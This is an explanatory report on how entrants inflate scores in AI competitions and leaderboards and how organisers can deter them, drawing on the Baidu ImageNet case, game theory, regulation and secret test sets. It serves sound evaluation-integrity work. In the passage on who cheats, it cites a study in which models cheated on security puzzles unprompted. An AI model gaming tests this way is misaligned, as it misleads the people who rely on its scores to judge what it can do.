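# Designing cheat-resistant AI competitions when entrants have commercial incentives

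## What AI competitions are and how entrants cheat

An AI competition is any event or standing leaderboard that ranks AI systems by a common test. An organiser sets the problems, runs the test and publishes the results. The entrants are the organisations that submit systems, and many are companies that sell the systems they enter. These companies benefit from a high score regardless of how they got it, but their customers and investors benefit only if the score is accurate, which they can rarely check.

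### Three kinds of competition

Prize contests run for a fixed period and pay the winners. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, use the word "competition" only for this kind of contest, in which independent teams work in parallel for a set time and an objective function ranks them. (Nearly all of them work at Kaggle, which hosts such contests, so they may slightly overrate the format.) A prominent example is the ARC Prize, whose contestants write programs to solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize (2025), the top team of 2025 scored 24.03% on puzzles that the organiser had kept private, and won $25,000. ARC Prize advertised more than $1 million in prizes for the whole contest, including a grand prize of $700,000.

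Standing leaderboards have no closing date. On Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, as Contrary Research describes. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Other leaderboards use a fixed set of problems and check the answers automatically. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and tries to fix the bug, and the project's own tests are run on the result.

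AI systems also enter contests designed for people, such as mathematics olympiads and programming championships. Companies run their systems on the contest problems, sometimes by arrangement with the organisers and sometimes independently. The problems are new on the day, and the public knows what a gold medal means. But rules written for human contestants usually place few limits on how many computers an entrant may use or how much people may help it.

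### Models, tests and access

A model is a large file of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on a set of examples, the training data. Researchers then try the model on problems they have held back, the test set, to find out whether it learned something general or only memorised the examples. If test problems or close variants get into the training data, by accident or by design, the score measures memory as well as ability. This is called contamination, and it is common. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues tested had detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets.

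Some companies publish their model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it (open weights). Others keep the weights private (closed weights) and sell access through an API, which lets outsiders send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. An organiser can run an open-weight model on its own machine, cut off from the internet, and know exactly which weights produced the answers. With a closed model, it normally has to send the problems to the entrant and sees only the answers that come back. Sculley and colleagues propose treating any test as leaked from the moment someone posts it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. This rule is harsh because it makes most tests of closed models single-use.

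### What a good result is worth

The most obvious reward for a high score is sales. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how launch posts and sales decks regularly feature scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-filtered version of SWE-bench. It also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers who had come to routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. Several business leaders told Axios (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026) that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch providers, which means a new ranking can still win them over.

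Funding is harder to attribute to a benchmark score, but Poetiq comes close to a clear example. The six-person company makes software that directs other companies' models. In early December 2025 it posted a result on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set behind the ARC Prize, that beat Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at half the cost per task. It then used OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.2 to reach 75%, 16 percentage points above the previous leader, according to *Poetiq*, Brannan's profile on the website of one of the company's investors. On 29 January 2026 Poetiq (2026) announced $45.8 million in seed funding in a press release that linked the money to the benchmark in its headline and first paragraph. The founders had come from Google DeepMind and might have raised a good sum without the score, but the company evidently thought it should lead with it.

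The evidence on share prices is weaker. In April 2026 an anonymous model called HappyHorse climbed to the top of a video-generation leaderboard, and on 10 April Alibaba claimed it, as Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026) reported. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 2.12% that day, by the account of Blockport's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Rankings*. Earlier in the same week they had risen 6.75% along with other technology shares, so 2% is well within the ordinary noise. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) offers something more systematic: around 29 releases of frontier models, the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive. But that is a response to new models, and it would be a stretch to read it as a response to their scores. (None of these accounts of Poetiq or Alibaba alleges any cheating.)

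Scores also help companies hire researchers, and did so before there was much to sell. Inverse's *Chinese Software Giant Baidu Cheats Its Way Past Google on AI Test* attributed big companies' interest in an obscure academic test in 2015 to recruiting, because the researchers they wanted to hire followed it.

Thin margins make cheating tempting. Arena's ratings use the scale of the Elo system from chess, on which a lead of *d* points means that the higher-rated side should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth among companies with 1,481. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 votes in 100 instead of 50, so a trick that gained OpenAI about three more votes in 100 would have moved it to first place. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), from the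 Japanese bank MUFG, republishes Arena's ranking but notes that the gap between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant.

### What counts as cheating

In this report, cheating means breaking a competition's rules, or an understanding that readers of its results rely on, to score higher. Understandings matter because a company can mislead people without breaking any written rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's 2025 Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores. Readers who see several scores listed under one product's name assume that one product earned them all. If LeCun's account is right, that assumption was false, regardless of what each benchmark's rules allowed.

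Entrants can also optimise for the test without breaking the rules. They may study the published format, practise on similar tasks and spend heavily on computing. Developers who aim at SWE-bench reportedly pick training examples that closely resemble its problems, which, *The Benchmark Trap* notes, has effects much like memorisation. The score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. But optimising for a test can also amount to real improvement. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which scores code-review tools by whether programmers act on their suggestions, acknowledges that the most sophisticated way to game it would be to make better suggestions.

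Honest mistakes can inflate a score as much as fraud. A company that trains on a large part of the web may train on a test set without knowing it. Organisers also make mistakes. In a Kaggle contest on detecting extraterrestrial signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so contestants could predict the answers from the file dates. An organiser who wants a correct ranking has to remove all such effects, and intent matters only when deciding on punishment.

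### Seven routes

Entrants who do cheat have a limited number of ways to go about it, and they often combine several.

1. Knowing the problems early. The entrant trains on the test problems, or studies them, before the run. This need not involve theft. In Kaggle's LANL Earthquake Prediction contest, a published research paper contained summary statistics and a graph of the test data, and a few teams found it and profited.

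2. Trying too often. Each scored attempt gives away a little about the test set, and the best of many attempts always owes something to luck.

3. Choosing what to report. Selective disclosure means running many variants or attempts and publishing only the best result, as companies did with private variants on Chatbot Arena, the subject of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Each attempt may be perfectly legitimate, but readers take the maximum for a typical performance.

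4. Human help during the run. A member of staff steers the system, picks the best of its answers or corrects a slip before submission. An organiser who receives only finished answers over a network has no direct way to notice.

5. Running a different or larger system than the declared one. The company behind an API can answer the organiser with a stronger model than its customers get, or let the usual model work for far longer.

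6. Exploiting the scorer. The entrant supplies whatever earns points in place of a solution. In the extraterrestrial-signals contest, the artificial signals had a different numerical precision from the real background noise, and that alone was enough to separate the two, with no astronomy required. Voting leaderboards have weak points of their own, because a model's rating depends on which opponents take part. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) calculates that adding ten copies of the most favourable rival would lift one model from 19th place to 4th, though other models of similar rank would move much less.

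7. Influence over the organiser. The entrant sways the choice of tasks, weights or rules, most obviously by funding the body that sets them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts this into a small economic model, in which a firm pays for "influence effort" that shifts a benchmark's weights towards its own strengths. The firm's incentive grows with the stakes and with the ease of influence. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it does mean that pressure on an organiser will rise just as its leaderboard starts to matter.

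A company may cheat as a matter of policy, or a single employee may cheat without their superiors knowing. In the best-known early scandal, the company and the employee disagreed about whether anyone had done wrong and, if so, who. The model itself may also cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the passes that models achieved on a set of security puzzles, although nobody had told them to cheat.

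### Baidu and the ImageNet server, 2015

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2015 its annual challenge was the leading contest in image recognition. Systems had to sort 100,000 test images into 1,000 categories. Entrants uploaded their answers to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned a score. The upload page carried the warning "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

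The limit protected the test set. A team that can score its system as often as it likes will adjust the settings to suit the test images, and the error rate will fall without the system getting better at recognising others. Teams were supposed to make such adjustments on separate practice data.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, first announced an error rate of 5.98%. Microsoft reached 4.94% and Google about 4.8% in February, and on 11 May 2015 Baidu reported a new record of 4.58% (AIwire, *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*, 2015). Three days later the organisers noticed irregularities in the use of their server. On 19 May ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had got round the weekly limit on submissions by creating multiple accounts, a matter that someone had "brought to our attention". The timing suggests that the record attracted the scrutiny. The server had accepted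 the extra submissions for more than five months, presumably because it counted them by account and had no way to link accounts held by the same group.

On 2 June, ImageNet's organisers published a second notice, which named Baidu. They reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 within five days in March. Two submissions a week over that period would have come to about 48. The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams, and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months.

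Baidu at first called the breach an "honest mistake", according to Chen in *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*. It then held an inquiry, concluded that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules in image recognition* identified him as Ren Wu. Baidu also introduced staff training and set up a scientific advisory board.

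Wu denied cheating. He told AIwire that the limit applied to each person, not each team, so the five people named on Baidu's paper could have made around 260 submissions between them. The rule can be read that way, but five people don't need 30 accounts, and 40 submissions in five days break the limit even on Wu's reading. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week and called this a mistake. His reading would also have let any company get extra attempts by adding names to its team.

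Luck from the extra attempts probably does not fully explain Baidu's lead over Google, which was 0.24 percentage points. *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*, a forum post, quotes the figures behind that lead from MIT Technology Review. With 100,000 images and an error rate near 4.6%, chance moves a measured score by about 0.07 points (one standard error). By a rough calculation, the best of 200 equally good and independent systems would therefore look about 0.18 points better than it really was. Baidu's variants must have shared most of their mistakes, so luck would have helped it less than that. The organisers also said the team could use the test results to decide which methods to develop next, and this calculation does not limit how much that helped. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post by an outsider, points to tight clusters in the team's submission history,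 one of them ending in the winning entry, and infers deliberate tuning. The pattern fits that explanation, but the blogger had no access to the team's own records.

The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* disputed that the affair was a scandal. It argued that even a valid result would have been routine engineering, and that the research community had found the problem and obtained a corrected paper within three weeks, which is how science is supposed to work. This seems right about the damage to science, but the record had already gained publicity, because MIT Technology Review reported it within two days of the paper's appearance.

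## When cheating pays

After the ImageNet affair, Baidu was excluded from the competition for a year, received some bad press and lost a senior researcher. Another company might decide that a world record was worth risking those consequences. Whether it would be right depends on three numbers.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an entrant gains *G* by cheating if nobody catches it and loses *L* if somebody does. *G* is what the higher score adds, in sales, funding and recruits, to what an honest entry would have earned. *L* covers penalties, lost customers and damage to the company's name. If the probability of getting caught is *p*, cheating pays on average when

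(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

To deter the entrant, the organiser has to raise *p* above *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of $20 million and a loss of $80 million, the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%.

This threshold is harder to reach than it may sound, because *p* is usually well below the detection rate of any single check. An organiser who checks half the entries, catches half the cheats among them and acts on 80% of what it finds has a *p* of 20%. False accusations raise the threshold by reducing the reward for honesty. If the organiser also wrongly punishes 5% of honest entrants, honest entrants lose an average of $4 million each, and the threshold becomes 24%.

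The formula describes a company that cares only about its average return. Many people wouldn't cheat however much they stood to gain, so the formula is best used to test whether the competition rewards those who would.

### Exposure that comes too late

So far we have assumed that a cheat who is caught loses the whole gain. But suppose a company announces a record, uses it to raise money, and is caught a year later. It already has the $20 million gain, so cheating pays when *G* > *pL*, and the threshold is *G*/*L*, or 25%. If the company also values a dollar lost next year at 80 cents today, *L* falls to $64 million and the threshold rises to 31%.

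These changes are modest because *L* is still large. They become much larger when the only consequence is an embarrassing news story, which might cost the company $1 million.

| What happens to a cheat who gains $20 million | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Caught at once, loses the gain and $80 million | 20% |
| Caught a year later, keeps the gain, loses $80 million | 25% |
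| Caught at once, loses the gain and $1 million | 95% |
| Caught a year later, keeps the gain, loses $1 million | No chance is high enough |

In the last case the company would cheat even if it were certain to get caught. This is true whenever the gain a company keeps after being caught is larger than its loss. Better detection alone can't fix this problem. The organiser has to catch cheats before they benefit, or find a heavier penalty.

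Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena shows how small the official consequences can be. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) recounts that Arena objected within days, saying Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and that Arena updated its policies. Meta denied the more serious accusation that it had trained on test sets. LeCun's remark about fudged results came only later.

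### Why organisers audit too little

Checking entries costs money, so an organiser who expects everyone to be honest would rather not check. But if the organiser stops checking, entrants can cheat safely. Game theorists call this an inspection game. It is stable only when both sides are unpredictable, with the organiser checking some of the time and entrants cheating some of the time.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out the standard version, in which a cheat keeps the gain even when punished. If an audit costs the organiser $50,000 and catching a cheat is worth $500,000 to it, auditing is worthwhile only if more than 10% of entrants cheat. With the $20 million gain and $80 million loss from before, cheating is worthwhile only if the organiser audits fewer than 25% of entries. When 10% of entrants cheat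 and the organiser audits 25% of entries, neither side can gain by changing what it does.

If the penalty doubles to $160 million, the audit rate falls to 12.5%, because entrants need less watching. The cheating rate stays at 10%, because it depends only on the organiser's costs and rewards, which haven't changed. In theory, then, a heavier penalty saves the organiser money but doesn't reduce cheating. Cheaper audits would reduce it, and so would a bigger reward for the organiser when it catches someone.

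People only partly behave this way. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play the game for money at the University of Leipzig, with some able to steal from each other and others able to pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the fine from 6 points to 25, for a theft worth 5, should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the middle half of the rounds, theft ran at 54–72% under the small fine and 33–52% under the large one, while inspections fell from 48–64% to 31–56%, much less than predicted. So heavier penalties deterred theft, apparently because people don't work out their opponents' incentives as thoroughly as the theory assumes. Companies with lawyers and a great deal at stake may behave more like the theory predicts than laboratory volunteers do.

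An organiser can also avoid the inspection game by announcing a fixed audit rate and keeping to it. Entrants then face a known *p*, so a heavier penalty does deter them. But it is hard to keep paying for audits in years when they find nothing. Errors in the checks also remain a problem. *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement* (Kirstein, 2014) finds that total deterrence is impossible while tests are imperfect.

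All this assumes that the organiser wants to catch cheats. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds to the game fans and sponsors who can leave after a doping scandal. The organiser then stops testing, because a positive test would drive away its audience, and the athletes dope. Under the usual assumptions, this is the only equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone). If the public can see whether serious tests took place, including those that found nothing, an equilibrium without doping becomes possible, but the doping one remains. A leaderboard whose income depends on public trust is in much the same position. Hiring a contractor to do the checks is not a sure remedy. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that if an authority sees only how many offenders the contractor catches, heavier punishment may reduce deterrence.

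### Cheating because rivals cheat

Entrants also consider what their rivals will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. *The Doping Game* (Scientific American, 2008) applies this to professional cycling, using invented but plausible figures. Winning the Tour de France is worth $10 million, and a year of racing on level terms is worth $1 million. A doper has a 10% chance of getting caught, which costs him $1 million. A clean rider among dopers has a 50% chance of losing his place on the team, which also costs $1 million. In a reformed version of the game, a doper has a 90% chance of getting caught and loses $5 million if he is, while the clean rider's chance of losing his place falls to 10%.

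| Expected payoff to one rider ($ million) | Rival is clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reform: stay clean | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Before reform: dope | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| After reform: stay clean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| After reform: dope | −3.5 | −4.4 |

Before the reform, doping pays a rider more whether or not his rival dopes, so the riders end up with $0.8 million each when they could have had $1 million. Even a rider who would race clean against clean rivals dopes if he expects them to. Shermer argues in *The Doping Dilemma* that just thinking everyone else is doping makes the temptation overwhelming. The reform makes racing clean the better choice in both cases, though a less drastic one would have worked. By the same arithmetic, the $5 million penalty makes doping against a clean rival unprofitable once the chance of getting caught passes 60%, compared with 82% under the old penalty. Even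 60% is far above any detection rate measured for drug testing in sport.

AI developers face a similar choice over contamination, the presence of test problems in training data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report in *Gaperon* that they did not remove test problems from the training data for their French and English language models, because they knew readers would compare these models with others whose makers had not cleaned their data thoroughly. They were unusually open about this decision. A company with a product to sell would have more reason than a research team to leave its data uncleaned, and less reason to disclose it.

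They also model the choice mathematically. Each developer picks a level of contamination and benefits according to how far it exceeds its rivals' average. Contamination also does direct harm, such as worsening performance elsewhere, and more of it makes detection more likely. In this model, the best level is the same whatever rivals do, so a developer can have reason to contaminate even if it doesn't suspect them of doing so. If any contamination is worthwhile, every developer increases it until a little more would add as much expected punishment as benefit, and none gains an advantage because they all choose the same level.

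Entrants can therefore choose how much to cheat, and the deterrence condition has to hold for small amounts of cheating as well as large ones. Suppose a slight leak of test problems is worth $2 million and exposure would still cost $80 million. The leak pays if the chance of exposure is below 2.4%, and a leak that small might have only a 1% chance of exposure.

### Gaming within the rules

Many ways of inflating a score break no rule and carry no penalty. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models this kind of gaming. Its model doesn't include detection or punishment, so it doesn't cover fraud.

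Contestants in the model divide their work between two kinds of effort. Creative effort draws on expertise and achieves more when the contestant is more able. In a contest to predict who survived a shipwreck, it might mean extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names as a clue to age and status. Mechanistic effort follows standard recipes, such as trying thousands of settings to see which scores best, and works equally well for everyone. Both raise the score, but the organiser wants creative effort because it is more likely to produce methods that work on new problems.

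Qiu and colleagues compare what people do in a contest with what they would do alone. The most able contestants respond to competition with more creative effort, while the least able add only mechanistic effort, a response the researchers call performance manipulation. Steeper prizes reduce this manipulation. With four contestants, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3, because each step up in rank is worth at least as much and some are worth more. Steeper prizes lead everyone to aim for a higher score, and because mechanistic effort has diminishing returns, more contestants find creative effort worthwhile.

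The researchers used nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants had shared from 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script. Expert contestants used 1.87 creative techniques on average, against 0.85 for the rest. They also used more mechanistic ones (15.95 against 12.92), but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared people within the same contest. The counts are rough. A stronger language model confirmed only 63.2% of the "creative" labels, and the researchers used its labels where the two models differed. Only about 3% of entries came with shared code, and contestants who share code may differ from those who don't.

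The data support the idea that ability shows up in creative work. They can't show that competition causes the extra mechanistic effort, because every script comes from a contest. The researchers did not test the prediction about prizes on data. An organiser worried about fraud has reason to be wary of that prediction anyway, because a steeper prize raises *G* for anyone who might win by cheating, and so raises the detection probability needed to deter them.

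Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) prove in *Leaderboard Incentives* that current leaderboards generally give companies that tune their models to a benchmark no stable point at which to stop. A company slightly behind can always gain by tuning just enough to overtake, and the one ahead then has a reason to respond. They propose that the organiser train every model on the same small set of practice material before the test, which uses up the easy gains. In their case study, after 3,000 training steps by the organiser, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The organiser must be able to train the models, so a company with closed weights would have to cooperate.

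### What an organiser or a court can take away

Disqualification is the mildest penalty because it only removes the score. If it does no other damage, the loss from being caught, *L*, is zero, and cheating pays at any probability of detection *p* below 1. A company that would not have placed honestly then has nothing to lose by cheating.

Bans take away future gains, so they hurt most when one competition dominates its field, as ImageNet did in 2015. A company banned from one leaderboard today can advertise its results on others. The organiser can easily withhold prize money until its checks are complete, but the prize is often the smallest part of the gain. The ARC Prize's top team won $25,000, far less than a company can raise in a funding round.

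Legal liability could make *L* much larger. US authorities have used both criminal and civil law against companies that make false statements about their AI, according to White & Case (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission treats such statements as securities fraud and brought its first such cases, against investment advisers, in 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The closest any regulator seems to have come to punishing a benchmark claim is the case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. In December 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim to one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports that the FTC's complaint cited a public ranking as evidence against the claim, since the software was not among the top 100 algorithms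 tested by NIST, the US standards institute. The company had not rigged that ranking. The final order bars unsupported accuracy claims, and the FTC's announcement mentions no fine.

In a similar case, Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53% on general content, Everything-PR reported. The proposed order required Workado to have reliable evidence for any such claim and to keep that evidence, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. Neither case concerned a leaderboard or contest ranking. The FTC has since cut back some of its AI enforcement but still pursues false statements about what products can do, according to a separate Holland & Knight briefing (2026).

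Even when regulators win a case against a cheat, the cheat may pay little. CFO Dive reported that the start-up Air AI took roughly $19 million from customers through what the FTC called deceptive marketing, and that its operators will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the full judgment. A young company with little to lose is therefore hard to deter with fines, however large.

Selective disclosure would be especially hard to prosecute. A company that publishes the best of 50 runs has reported a real score, so a regulator would have to show that leaving out the other 49 misled buyers or investors. An organiser can make prosecution easier by requiring each entrant to sign a statement of which system it is entering and how many variants it has tried. If the entrant lies, it has broken a contract, and a regulator has a specific false statement to cite.

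## Keeping the problems secret until the run

An entrant can't memorise a problem it has never seen, so organisers can do a lot to stop companies training on the test by preparing new problems and keeping them secret until entrants can no longer change their systems. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) sets out most of the steps for such an exam for language models, but it is only a proposal. Most of the practical experience comes from First Proof, a nonprofit led by mathematicians, which tested AI systems on unpublished research problems three times in 2026.

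### Writing and screening the problems

The people who write the problems are the first who could leak them. Cruz and Aji propose inviting the public to submit tasks that are hard for language models and barring contributors from entering the same round. First Proof went further, requiring contributors to its second batch to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

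The organiser then has to check that each problem is new. Searching the web for matching phrases finds copies but misses the same idea in different words. A better check is to give the problem to a capable model and see whether it finds a shortcut. First Proof did this and dropped two problems from its second batch. One reduced immediately to a published result, and a model's search found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly.

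This check can still miss problems that are solvable by adapting a published proof. The geometer Richard Schwartz had recently settled a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. He gave First Proof a variant, worded so that nobody could apply his published theorem directly. The screening models failed to solve it. In the real test, three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and several of the answers reused his terminology without citing him. Finding and adapting the right proof is a useful skill, but these solutions were not original mathematics.

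Screening with a model also means showing the problem to the company that runs it. For First Proof's first batch, the organisers switched off the option to share their queries for training, but *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that Google would still keep the queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they used only models available with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider promises not to store the query. This ruled out screening with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later took the test. Screening can also bias the results, because if the organiser throws out every problem that one model solves, the final set will be unusually hard for that model. Screening with models from several companies is fairer.

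Once the set is final, only a small committee should have access. The organiser can log who opens the file and give each reader a slightly different wording, so that a leak can be traced to its source. These measures don't help if an entrant has access by agreement, as OpenAI does to part of FrontierMath, a private set of mathematics problems that it funded.

### Committing to the file

Entrants also need protection from the organiser, who could drop a problem after seeing that a favoured company had failed it. A hash commitment to the problem set, published before the run, would expose the change.

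A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the most common choice, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash.

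1. Put the problems, answers and scoring code into one archive, together with a long random string.
2. Compute the archive's hash and publish it, with a reliable date, before any entrant sees a problem.
3. Release the archive after the contest.
4. Let anyone compute the hash of the released archive and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the archive has not changed since that date.

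The random string prevents guessing. An answer key for 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each has about a trillion possible versions. If the organiser committed only to the key, a single graphics card could hash every version within minutes and find the match.

A matching hash doesn't prove that nobody leaked the file. Copying a file doesn't change its hash, so the final check would succeed even if an entrant had been studying the problems for a month. A match also doesn't show that the problems were new or the answers correct. An organiser that quietly publishes several hashes can later open whichever archive suits it, so it should announce in advance where the one valid hash will appear.

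First Proof posted the answers to its first batch of problems in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later. An organiser can start a contest the same way, by sending out the encrypted problems early and releasing the key to everyone at the same moment. But if the key leaks before then, anyone with the file can use it to read the problems.

Cruz and Aji say the organiser should disclose and correct any scoring mistake it finds during the contest, then rerun every entry. Outsiders can still use the original hash to see exactly what changed.

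After the contest, the organiser publishes the problems and answers so that others can look for errors and for overlaps with older material. First Proof also releases the referees' reports, the systems' logs and their source code. Publication makes the problems useless for future contests, because developers can then train on them, but the organiser should not plan to reuse a test that closed models have already taken.

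### One use per set

Once an organiser has sent its problems to a closed model, the model's owner can read and store them, and the organiser can't tell what happens to them next. Staff might work out the solutions and add them to the training data, or the text might end up there by accident. The first run may therefore be clean, but the organiser can't assume that a second one is. This is why Sculley and colleagues treat a test as leaked once it has been sent over a network. An organiser can reuse problems more safely by running the models itself on an offline computer, as ARC Prize does with the hidden puzzles in its prize contest.

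Problems can leak even within a single round. First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, giving each 24 hours. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), one of them, ProofCouncil, calls models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Running it therefore gave the problems to all three companies, two of which had their own entries. If those entries had run a day later, their owners could have used the day to prepare. There is no sign that either did, but an organiser can remove the opportunity by running all the entries at once, or by running the model owners' entries first. Problems can also leak through web search, because a system may put parts of them into its queries. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that three of the five systems had web search switched on.

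### What happens when the problems are new

The best-known test of whether secrecy matters used school arithmetic. OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems, in 2021, and by April 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how much of this was memorization, so they paid people to write more than 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, without help from language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes the new set, GSM1k.

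A model that has learned arithmetic should do equally well on the old and new problems, provided they are equally hard. To check whether the sets were comparable, Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick out the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

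Many models still did worse on it. Scores fell for Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models at almost every size, and fell by less for the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The largest drop was 13% in the first version of the paper, a figure that Cruz and Aji repeat, but 8% in the final version. Scores for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google barely fell.

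The leading companies' models may have held their scores even if the test was in their training data. Mistral Large, Mistral's flagship, held its score when the company's smaller models didn't, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems even if it has memorised the old ones. If so, the drop measures how much memorisation inflated a score. A drop doesn't prove contamination either. One of the models that fell most showed little sign of having memorised GSM8k's wording, and its developers may have trained it on similar material.

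Zhang and colleagues had to send their new problems to the owners of closed models too. They doubted that the companies would train on them, but held back a few finished problems in case they did. If a later model does much better on the used problems than on the reserve, the used ones have probably leaked. But a small reserve can reveal only a large leak, and like the other problems, it can be used only once.

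More recent comparisons come from programming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark, which OpenAI had released in 2024, as "increasingly contaminated". A rival, SWE-rebench, keeps collecting new bug reports, and its February edition used reports filed between 2 January and 1 March 2026 in 46 software projects. The top six models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the new problems, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*. AI Productivity takes this as a sign that some models owed their scores to contamination. That may be right, but the old test may also have become too easy to separate good models, which would produce the same pattern without any cheating.

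### Questions with no published answer

A test is easier to keep secret if its problems are collected after entries close. In December 2024, Konwinski (2024), a software entrepreneur, offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. Entries to the first round of this contest, the K Prize, closed on 12 March 2025, and 616 teams took part. The organisers began collecting the test only after that deadline (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). They used bug reports that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub since the deadline, so no insider could have passed the test to an entrant before entries closed.

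The winner, an engineer from Brazil, fixed 9 of 120 bugs, or 7.5%, and received $50,000, ITC.ua reported. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 75%. Konwinski was unsure how much of the gap came from contamination and how much from the difficulty of collecting new bugs, according to *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. The K Prize was also for open-source systems, whereas any system could appear on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The results came out in late July, six weeks later than planned, and none seem to have come out for any later round.

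CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has worked on a similar principle since 1994. Laboratories determining a protein's structure by experiment give the organisers its chemical sequence before they publish the structure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. If a structure becomes public too early, the organisers cancel that target. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and biologists could take the result seriously because the answers had not been available to train on. CASP still relies on the laboratories' discretion, since someone there knows the answer.

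First Proof relies on mathematicians in the same way. Its contributors have solved their problems but not published the proofs. For the first batch, in February 2026, it released the problems to everyone and let people run their own systems. Hiding the answers didn't make those results comparable. OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked some of its solutions as the best of a few attempts. From the second batch onwards, the organisers ran every test themselves. The four systems in that batch together solved seven of the ten problems, and the best solved six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

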